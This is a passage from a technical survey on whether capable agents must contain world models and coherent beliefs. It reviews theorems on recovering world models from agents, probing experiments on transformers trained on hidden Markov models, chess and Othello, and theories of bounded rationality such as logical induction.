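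|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door, and each push opens it with an unknown probability P. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a red button, push the door 50 times, and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or it can press a blue button, push the door 50 times, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The buttons don't affect the door, so the robot's choice of button only shows which result it is betting on.

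If P is 0.5, the door opens at most 24 times with probability 0.444 and at most 25 times with probability 0.556. A perfect agent therefore presses blue for every k up to 24 and red from 25 onwards. Dividing the switching point by the number of pushes gives 25/50, the correct probability. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for returning to the door and pushing it, the other for the result. The button press adds one more, so 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101.

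An imperfect agent can switch too early or too late, but only where the two bets are nearly equal. With δ = 0.1, the robot can't press red at k = 24, because a success rate of 0.444 is less than 90% of the 0.556 that blue would give, so it still switches at 25. The general bound of 0.075 is looser because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which covers every combination of P, n and δ.

The result remains useful even when the failure rate is high. With a failure rate of δ = 0.9, the bound for the door rises to 0.22, but increasing the depth to 1,001 lowers it to 0.07. An evaluator can bound δ without knowing the best policy. If an agent succeeds at least half the time on every goal, δ is at most 0.5, because no policy succeeds more than 100% of the time.

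The theorem allows the agent to know very little about rare events. If P is 0.001 and the other values are as before, the allowed error is about 0.005, five times P. The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues stress that the agent need not use it to plan.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The door problem works because the agent has to compare long sequences of events. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent whose goals all concern the very next state reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action makes the target most likely. If it chooses action a over action b, then a is at least as likely to succeed, but both could succeed 1% of the time or 99% of the time.

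This result applies to agents that output actions. A language model outputs probabilities, so we can read its one-step predictions directly even if it never looks further ahead.

### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler form of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of several amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the mean error.

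| Steps of experience | Questions of depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any agent. The method worked anyway because the agents did well on average. Beyond a depth of 100, longer questions hardly helped, probably because the remaining error came from the agents themselves. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives a typical error of about 0.03.

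The agents in this experiment learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The results therefore show that the method can extract a model from an agent's choices, but they don't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up with one. Planning is also easy with 20 states, so limited compute wouldn't have kept these agents from meeting the theorem's premise.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

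*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that always tosses a coin between red and blue achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet nothing can be inferred from its choices. For the door example with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.12 for randomised agents instead of 0.075.

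Cifuentes also shows that a small set of simpler goals is enough to estimate a transition's probability, P, from agents that don't randomise. Each goal offers only two alternatives, such as the transition happening once or failing to happen k times in a row. If P is 0.1, an optimal agent starts to prefer the single success when k reaches 22, because 0.9^22 is just below 0.1. A switch at k = 22 places P between 0.099 and 0.103. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

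The theorem still holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that can't see where it is will eventually reach the door by moving at random. Only its first decision, between red and blue, requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent sees, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

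Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly. This caveat matters a great deal for agents with limited compute.

### An environment that is easy to predict and hard to control

In an environment built from a one-way permutation f, the best efficient agent can fail to meet the premise. In the simplest version, the state is a 128-bit string x, and an action replaces it with f(x). This version can violate the theorem's assumptions, because applying f repeatedly stays within one cycle, which may not include every string. Providing several permutations might connect all the strings, but we would then also need to assume that routes between them are hard to find.

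A version with two 128-bit strings, an input and an output, satisfies all the assumptions. The agent sees both strings. It can flip any single bit of the input, or apply f to the input and write the result over the output. There are finitely many states (2^256), and the rules never change. The agent can get from any state to any other in at most 257 steps by setting the input to the string that f turns into the desired output, applying f, and then setting the input to its desired value.

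Suppose the agent has 129 steps to make the output equal to a particular string t. With unlimited compute, it can work out which input produces t, flip at most 128 bits and apply f, so it always succeeds. An efficient agent that could do this for more than a negligible share of targets could invert f. The environment is deterministic, so an agent that doesn't randomise either always reaches a given target or never does. An efficient one therefore has a failure rate of 1 on almost every target, which makes the theorem's bound infinite. Yet the agent may have the code for f and predict the result of every action perfectly.

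| Task | Unlimited compute | Best efficient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result of the next action | Always right | Always right |
| Make the output equal t within 129 steps | Always succeeds | Fails on almost every t |
| Make the output equal t eventually | Always succeeds | Succeeds after up to 2^128 attempts |

This example depends on the deadline. The theorem's definition of a goal doesn't mention deadlines, but a sequence of up to 129 "next" sub-goals has the same effect if all but the last accept any state. The theorem's premise therefore includes this task once n is at least 129, and no efficient agent satisfies that premise.

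The proof, however, uses only goals without deadlines. A patient agent can try one input after another until it gets the output it wants, using very little compute per step. Its failure rate on the proof's goals is zero, so its first actions reveal f exactly. But at a billion attempts per second, a single search could take about 10^22 years. With any realistic time limit, the agent fails whichever of the two options it chooses, so low regret no longer requires an informative choice.

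A chess beginner can know exactly how each move changes the board and still lose positions that a perfect player would win. Low regret implies a good model, but the converse is false because an agent with a good model still has to find a plan.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind, concluding that agents with a guaranteed failure rate are effectively confined to domains where it is feasible both to learn a model and to plan with it over long horizons. Elsewhere, an agent is not guaranteed to generalise to long tasks. In the one-way environment, the model is easy to learn, but planning with it is infeasible.

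### What an agent must remember

The agents in the 2025 theorem have only one environment to learn. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that could be in any of several environments and has to work out from experience which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that state.

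Let ε be how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible, g the reward it loses by choosing a wrong action in that state, and ρ the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the state. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the distributions of the agent's memory in the two environments differ by at least

1 − 2ε/(ρg)

on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. With ε = 0.05, g = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the difference is at least 0.8.

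A second theorem shows when the memory also contains a model of the environment. If the memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a rich set of test goals, a decoder can recover approximate transition probabilities from it. This is less surprising than the first theorem. The values of the test goals are averages over the next state, so assuming that they can be predicted from the memory comes close to assuming that the memory contains the model.

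Yamin and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with a corridor that ended at a fork. The goal was to reach the upper or the lower end, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls were swapped without warning. An agent that saw its last three steps succeeded 88% of the time, and two recurrent agents 75% and 78%. When these agents returned to the fork after trying one branch, a simple classifier applied to their internal state identified with at least 97% accuracy whether the controls were swapped.

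An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, although always pressing the same button at the fork would give 50%. The theorem explains why the agent couldn't do well in both versions, but not why it did worse than 50%. Yamin and colleagues attribute that to conflicting training signals at the fork. Training therefore failed to find a better policy that needed no memory, as we would expect if gradient descent sets the limit.

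These theorems also measure performance against all policies, however much computation they need. Suppose the only clue to the controls is an encrypted sign in the corridor, and the agent gets a single attempt at the fork. An unbounded agent could decrypt the sign and always succeed, but an efficient agent would have to guess, so its regret would be too high for the memory theorem to apply.

### Regret against the best bounded agent

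None of these theorems compares an agent with the best agent possible within the same compute budget, as Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality would require. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) compares agents with a fixed storage capacity and a fixed budget of work, which covers reading observations, choosing computations and updating beliefs. A theorem about bounded agents could use this kind of accounting as its premise.

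Richens and colleagues consider another change, judging the agent by its own model of the environment. If the agent's actions are nearly optimal according to that model, the same method recovers the model, even if that model is false. This allows for mistaken beliefs but still requires nearly perfect planning. An efficient agent in the one-way environment would not meet this requirement either, because its model is already correct.

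We could adapt the definition of δ by replacing the best of all policies with the best policy in the budget. But the existing proof would no longer work, because it relies on the best policy always being able to return to the state where it tests a transition. When it can always return, the probability of winning each bet depends only on P. If returning takes too much compute, the agent's choice between red and blue may reflect how hard it is to reach the door. A bounded theorem could therefore cover only transitions that an agent can test repeatedly within its budget.

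The budget must also be large enough to make a model useful. If only one policy fits within it, that policy has zero regret by definition, even if it ignores its surroundings. The proof of multicalibration deals with a similar problem by comparing a network with a slightly larger one. An equivalent proof here would show that an agent lacking some transition probability could do noticeably better with a small addition that supplies and uses it. It would have to count the resources needed to plan with the new information as well as those needed to store it.

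Even then, the recovered model might differ from the true one. Suppose a light flashes red or green according to a secure pseudorandom generator, and the agent can see the flashes but not the seed. The best efficient agent would bet as if each colour had probability 1/2, and we would recover that probability from its bets even after the flashes determine the seed. In such an environment, a theorem about bounded agents could at most guarantee a model that no efficient test can distinguish from the true one.

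## Experiments on whether trained networks hold the predicted internal states

The theorems about world models let us infer an internal state from good performance. Researchers who generate their own training data can check for such a state directly, by calculating the information an ideal predictor would have after each token and looking for it inside a trained network.

### The belief states of a small source

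In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on token sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. One such model, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, one matched to each state. In one version, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the token matched to the resulting state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.2.

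An ideal observer sees only the tokens and keeps a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The three hidden states, A, B and C, each start at 1/3, and one A token raises the probability of state A to 0.6. The source may then change state, which lowers that probability to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48, and a second A token raises it to 0.73. Further A tokens can raise it to at most 0.82.

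A belief state made up of three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues recorded the trained network's residual stream, a list of 64 numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the three probabilities. In the last layer, the sums reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. The match emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting many numbers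 to a chosen shape.

### What a linear map can show

Good prediction on Mess3 already implies part of this result. In the version above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of state A. A network that outputs accurate probabilities must therefore encode the belief state in some form.

A second source gives a stronger test because many of its belief states give the same prediction for the next bit. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can be in any of 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the network's representations of these states with distances between the true belief states, and found an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95. For distances between next-bit predictions, it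 was only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that don't affect predictions of the next bit but can affect predictions of later ones. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

A linear map shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it or that the network computed it by updating its previous belief state with Bayes' rule. Shai and colleagues note that they did not test for such updating. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Since optimal prediction doesn't require the linear form, its presence in trained networks is evidence about which solutions gradient descent finds.

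### An update shaped by attention

Bayes' rule updates the belief state one token at a time, but attention reads all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived an update that fits this parallel form. It starts with the probabilities before any token and adds a separate correction for each one:

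constrained belief = Pr(state) + Σ_s [Pr(state | token s) − Pr(state)]

"State" means the current hidden state, and each correction is the change that token s would cause if it were the only evidence. In the example above, a token's correction is multiplied by 0.55 at each step. After two A tokens, the rule gives state A a value of 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.15 = 0.75, close to the exact 0.73. After a long run of A tokens, it gives 0.93 when the exact value is 0.82, because it does not account for overlap in the tokens' evidence.

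In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the activations just after attention formed a fractal that differed from the Bayesian one and closely matched the update constrained by the architecture. The feed-forward part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then warped this pattern into something close to the Bayesian fractal, which is the unbounded optimum. The match after attention was best when a state emitted its own token with probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

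The theory also predicts when a single attention head will fail. If the source moves to each other state with probability x, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. When x is above 1/3, this factor is negative, so the correction switches sign at every step. One head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, networks with one head represented the belief states incompletely and had higher loss. Adding a second head solved the problem, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

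Mozer and colleagues point out that such sources suit transformers because a few layers can compute the whole series of updates as a single function of all the tokens. These experiments therefore don't test sources whose updates must be computed one after another.

### When a network departs from the Bayesian answer

The topic model at the start had one optimum for a known list of topics and another for new topics. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied the same contrast with linear regression. Each training sequence showed a transformer up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and one output. The output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the eight weights came from a fixed list of tasks.

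The predictor with the lowest training loss compares the examples with every task on the list of training tasks. Ridge regression, a standard method that favours small weights, ignores the list and is optimal for new tasks drawn in the same way. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the list-based predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more, it moved towards ridge regression, although the list-based predictor still had a lower training loss. Training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the list-based predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when it was above.

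Ridge regression is Bayesian, with a prior that covers all possible tasks. The network's answer is non-Bayesian only relative to a prior limited to the list of tasks it trained on. Departing from the Bayesian answer under that narrower prior helped the network on new tasks but left it with a higher training loss.

Limited capacity explains part of this. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. But widening the larger network did not change its threshold, nor did training the smaller one for four times as long. Storage alone is an unlikely cause, because a list of 32,768 tasks contains about 262,000 numbers, while a standard transformer with the larger network's dimensions has about 1.6 million weights. Comparing the examples with every task may be harder than storing the list.

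Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the shift as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They model a trained network's output as a weighted average of the list-based and general predictions. The general predictor has more weight early in training because it is simpler, but the list-based one gains weight as training data accumulate because its loss is lower. With three fitted parameters, this model closely predicted transformers' outputs throughout training on three kinds of task. The trade-off resembles Finzi and colleagues' sum of program length and loss, so it supports the view that a bounded optimum matters. However, a good fit to outputs doesn't identify what inside the network penalizes complexity.

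Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside two-layer transformers for the cause. The training sequences came from a fixed list of Markov chains, sources with ten visible states in which each state depends only on the one before. They found two thresholds in the length of the list:

| Length of the list | What the network does |
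|---|---|
| Below the first threshold | Memorises the chains |
| Between the thresholds | Learns a general method, then replaces it with memorised chains |
| Above the second threshold | Appears to keep the general method |

The general method looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The first threshold comes from competition during training between the circuits for the two methods, as expected if gradient descent sets the limit. Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can encode and retrieve, which fits the bounded view. They infer where the second threshold lies from how long the network takes to abandon the general method. That time grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so a finite run cannot confirm that the general method is permanent.

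### Orbits, lattices and Othello

In other domains, networks predict well but don't extrapolate as the expected model would. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

They then applied an inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state of the system. The probe tests whether the network's outputs on other inputs also depend on that state. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network's outputs were often similar for very different states and different for similar states.

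Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance between them. The search returned a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a single mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned separate heuristics that don't generalise.

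The force test may be partly unfair. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. The mass is therefore hard to infer from the orbit, and a Bayes-optimal predictor of positions would have almost no use for it. The difficulty of inferring mass doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

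This objection doesn't apply to the results on a much simpler source, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions and can't step off either end. The transformer's top prediction was always a legal move. But on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the model scored only 0.48 for giving the same label to sequences that end at the same position. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78.

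Training on Othello games didn't improve the transformer's score, which was 0.70, against 0.71 for a transformer that started the probe's tasks from random weights. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often output a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks group states that allow the same next tokens. The theorem about world models doesn't rule this out, since it applies to agents that achieve long sequences of goals.

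### Chess against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether an opponent could make chess models play illegal moves. They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, on random or high-quality games and with four training objectives. The opponent played White and always chose the legal move after which the model assigned the highest probability to an illegal reply.

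Models trained on the large datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in test games. If errors were independent, a model with 99.75% accuracy would make an illegal move in about 16% of games with 70 replies. Against the attacker, the model trained with ordinary next-token prediction on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games. Errors are rare in typical games but easy for an attacker to cause, which is consistent with Li and Teng's argument about rare openings.

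A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much sounder, failing in fewer than 40% of games, but that result depended on familiar openings. When games began with 20 random legal moves, the attack succeeded in 67% of them, and with 60 random moves it succeeded in 86%. Balogh and Jelasity think that a model trained on human games concentrates its probability on sensible moves in familiar positions, and so looks sound without having learned the general rules. For models trained on random games, increasing the training set from 500,000 to ten million games reduced the success rate of an opponent playing random legal moves from 95% to 67%, but barely weakened the strongest attack.

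Balogh and Jelasity also fitted linear maps that recover the board from the last layer. One attack chose moves that made the recovered board as inaccurate as possible. When it led a model trained on a large dataset to play an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the recovered board too. The model therefore often played an illegal move even though the information needed to reject it was present. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the recovered board has little causal role in the model's predictions. They support this by showing that the gradients for predicting the board and the next token were almost perpendicular. This is weak evidence, because random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also almost perpendicular. Earlier layers could also use the board in a form that a map from the last layer misses.

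### Comparing the two groups

On Mess3, the exact update takes little computation, and an error in the belief state soon raises the loss. In chess and Othello, a network can confuse two boards for several moves without raising its loss if they allow the same likely continuations. Networks therefore plausibly learn the predicted state on small sources and learn shortcuts where these save capacity and rarely raise the loss.

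The experiments also differ in what they test. The belief-state studies read activations on sequences from the training source, while the other two test behaviour on new tasks or unusual games. A network could pass the first kind of test and fail the second. The five-position walker's state is even simpler than a Mess3 belief state, which suggests that the kind of test matters as well as the size of the domain. Running the inductive bias probe on a network trained on Mess3 would help separate these two explanations.

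### A source with a costly update

To distinguish the three views, researchers need a source whose exact belief state is easy to calculate but hard for a transformer to compute in one pass. One candidate extends the five-cup task. The cups start in an unknown order, tokens report swaps, and occasional tokens name the cup in one place, sometimes wrongly. The belief state is 120 probabilities, one for each order, and a short program can update it exactly. The control would be a pointer on a clock with 120 positions, with similarly unreliable sightings. It also has 120 hidden states, but its moves can be added in any order.

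Researchers would train networks of many depths and widths on both sources and measure how far their predictions and recovered belief states are from the exact ones. They would also alter the activations to represent a different belief state and check whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires, because the linear map could recover belief states that the network doesn't use.

If networks approach the unbounded optimum as they scale, larger ones should get closer to the exact belief state on both sources. If they instead approach the best predictor of a given depth, they should track the cups exactly up to some sequence length and then approximate, for example by ignoring old sightings, while still tracking the clock. These predictions are hard to tell apart if the networks get deeper but the sequences stay short, so the sequences must get longer too. To test whether gradient descent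 sets the limit, researchers could compare trained networks with hand-compiled ones on the cups, as Saldyt and Kambhampati did for graph search. Results from He et al. on tracking five objects suggest that the trained networks would do worse.

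## Whether bounded agents must have coherent beliefs and preferences

The belief-state experiments compare a network's probabilities with the correct ones. Coherence is a weaker requirement, because it requires only that an agent's probabilities be consistent with each other and that its preferences contain no cycles or similar faults. According to two classical arguments, an incoherent agent can be exploited. Writers on AI risk have used these arguments to predict that capable AI systems will act as if they maximised a utility function. Both arguments leave out the resources that computation uses.

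### Sure losses and money pumps

The argument about beliefs treats a probability as a price. An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.4 will buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the agent's own prices that makes the agent lose whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) considers an agent that prices an event above a broader event that contains it. Suppose the agent prices heavy rain at 50 cents and any rain at 40. A bettor sells the agent a heavy-rain ticket, buys an any-rain ticket from it, and keeps the 10-cent difference. Whenever the heavy-rain ticket pays out, the any-rain ticket does too, so the agent loses at least 10 cents whatever the weather.

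*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. The theorem states that the probabilities an agent gives to a finite list of events are consistent with some probability distribution exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. A Dutch book is a combination of bets, priced at the agent's probabilities, that makes a profit in every outcome. It is easy to prove that consistent probabilities rule out a Dutch book, because every combination of bets then has an expected profit of zero under the distribution.

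The argument about preferences uses trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap an item for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays again to get A back. It has lost three cents, and a trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles rank every pair, contain no cycles, and satisfy continuity and independence, the agent chooses as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Philosophers still dispute whether money pumps justify all four conditions. For example, an agent that can't rank two options can avoid the pump by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up.

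### A bet on a prime number

A logical truth holds in every possible outcome, so a coherent agent must give it probability 1. Otherwise the agent would sell, for less than a dollar, a ticket that always pays a dollar. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent is therefore logically omniscient.

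About 2% of 100-digit numbers that are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 are prime. An agent that has checked such a number for only those four divisors might reasonably charge 2 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is prime. That price is incoherent, because the correct price is zero or a dollar. But a bettor who knows no more than the agent can't tell whether to buy or sell, and breaks even on average.

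A bettor with a computer can test whether the number is prime in well under a second. Given 1,000 such numbers, 20 of them prime, the bettor sells the agent 980 worthless tickets for $19.60 and makes another $19.60 by buying the 20 that pay. The average profit is about 4 cents per number. If each test cost 5 cents, the bettor would lose money despite always being right.

If the agent instead offers even odds on a binary digit of the smaller prime factor of a 2,048-bit product, the price is just as incoherent, but only someone who already knows the factors, such as the person who multiplied them, can feasibly exploit it. How exploitable an agent is therefore depends on what its opponents can compute as well as on its own beliefs.

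### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues replace "no Dutch book" with a condition on opponents with limited computation. A reasoner sets a price each day for every sentence of a formal language, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is a program that buys and sells each day based on the prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, takes "efficiently computable" to mean polynomial time but notes that the definition doesn't depend on this choice.

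The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of proof. The proof relies on a rule that a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. If a trader buys at low prices and sells at high ones, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. If it buys at every price, the reasoner can charge a dollar, and the trader can't profit. The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one, limits what each can lose, and sets each day's prices close to a point where the combined trader can't profit.

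Many properties follow. Suppose a program can list pairs of claims that exclude each other, and the reasoner's prices for these pairs keep totaling well over a dollar. A trader could sell both tickets in each pair and profit without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to keep each pair's total from going much above a dollar, often long before anyone proves or refutes the individual claims. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7. In the limit, its prices obey all the laws of probability.

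The guarantee is weak at any finite time. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so it could price two contradictory claims at a dollar each for the first billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and say it uses resources inefficiently. The theory therefore describes what coherence could mean for a reasoner that keeps thinking, but does not predict how coherent a particular trained network will be.

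### Bounded decisions and estimates

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) covers agents that face an endless series of decisions, each time choosing an option and estimating its reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent must not keep overestimating its own rewards. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more than the agent expects, and follow those whose recommendations earn at least the reward they predict. Suppose the agent chooses each day between 3 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if a new 100-digit number is prime. One hypothesis runs the primality test and recommends the ticket, predicting a dollar, only when the number is prime. Its predictions are always correct, so the agent must learn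 to follow it.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass instead subtract a penalty for computation from the agent's payoff. In their approach, which *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) reviews, the agent chooses among programs, and the penalty depends on the chosen program's complexity, for example its running time. For someone who can trade prime tickets at 2 cents, a program that tests each number earns about 4 cents more per number than one that guesses. The testing program is the better choice only if the penalty per test is less than that.

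This approach needs the expected payoff of every program, and *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) acknowledges that calculating the probabilities can take a lot of computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the stronger objection that we can't expect estimates from unfinished computations to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. This objection is weaker if a designer with more computing power chooses the program in advance, as in Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality.

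Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, applies Bayesian ideas to questions that have definite answers but are too hard to solve exactly. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. Leaving out technical parameters, an efficient estimator P is optimal if every efficient rival Q satisfies

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + a term that vanishes as the questions get larger

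As with multicalibration, E[(P − f)·S] must then be close to zero for every efficient, bounded function S(x), because otherwise a small correction would lower the squared error.

It also makes the estimates nearly consistent. Suppose P is an optimal estimate that a number is prime, and P′ is an optimal estimate that it is not. The two errors, P − f and P′ − (1 − f), add up to P + P′ − 1, so this sum, like each error, has an average product near zero with every efficient S. Choosing S = P + P′ − 1 shows that the average square of the sum is near zero. The two estimates therefore add up to almost exactly 1 on most random numbers, though they can still contradict each other on rare ones.

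| Theory | What survives of coherence | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and colleagues | All the laws of probability | In the limit, with efficiently generated patterns learned earlier |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Good rewards compared with efficient hypotheses, but no consistency between individual beliefs | Over infinitely many decisions |
| Halpern and colleagues | Maximising expected utility in the choice of program, but not in the program's outputs | At once, if the probabilities are given |
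| Kosoy | Laws such as the one for an event and its opposite, on average over questions | As the questions get larger |

### Incoherent by design

Even an agent that knows all the relevant probabilities may be unable to combine them. A Bayesian network gives the probabilities of each of its many variables in terms of the few that directly affect it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is too.

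A simple construction shows why an approximation doesn't help. Let n fair coins set the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and let an alarm go off only if another 2n coins all land heads. The agent learns that at least one of two things happened, that the formula came out true or that the alarm went off, and must estimate the probability that the formula came out true. If any setting of the variables makes the formula true, it comes out true with probability at least 2^−n. The alarm's probability is only 2^−2n, so the agent should be almost certain that the formula came out true. If no setting makes the formula true, the right answer is zero. A method whose estimates were always within 0.4 of the right answer would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-hard problem. These are worst cases, and exact inference is fast in some networks, such as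 those shaped like trees.

Checking beliefs for consistency can be just as hard. If an agent assigns probability 1 to every formula in a long list, its beliefs are coherent only if all the formulas can be true together, and deciding whether they can is again the satisfiability problem.

Repairing an inconsistency can be a poor use of time even when the repair is easy. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. The total squared error of the two forecasts is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both to 0.5 always lowers the error to 0.50. But suppose the forecaster only has time either to make this repair or to look at a weather map, which shows a 90% chance of rain. It looks at the map, raises the first forecast to 0.9, and lowers the second only to 0.3. The forecasts are still incoherent, but their expected error is now 0.22. The best program for a machine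 with limited time may therefore leave the inconsistency in place.

### Whether exploitable inconsistencies disappear

A defender of coherence can reply that only the inconsistencies someone can exploit are worth removing. An agent loses no money in bets from a flaw nobody can find, and if an opponent can find a flaw with little computation, the agent probably can too. A capable agent would then look coherent to any observer with no more computing power than it has. *From Prompts to Posteriors* adds that small flaws matter too, because a bettor can make any sure profit as large as desired by multiplying the stakes.

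The reply works best for an agent that has to accept large bets from anyone. An agent that can limit its stakes, or stop trading with someone who keeps winning, also limits its losses. Defence can also take more work than attack, because an opponent needs only one contradiction, while an agent that wants to be safe in advance must check every combination of its claims. Among 1,000 claims there are 499,500 pairs and over 166 million triples.

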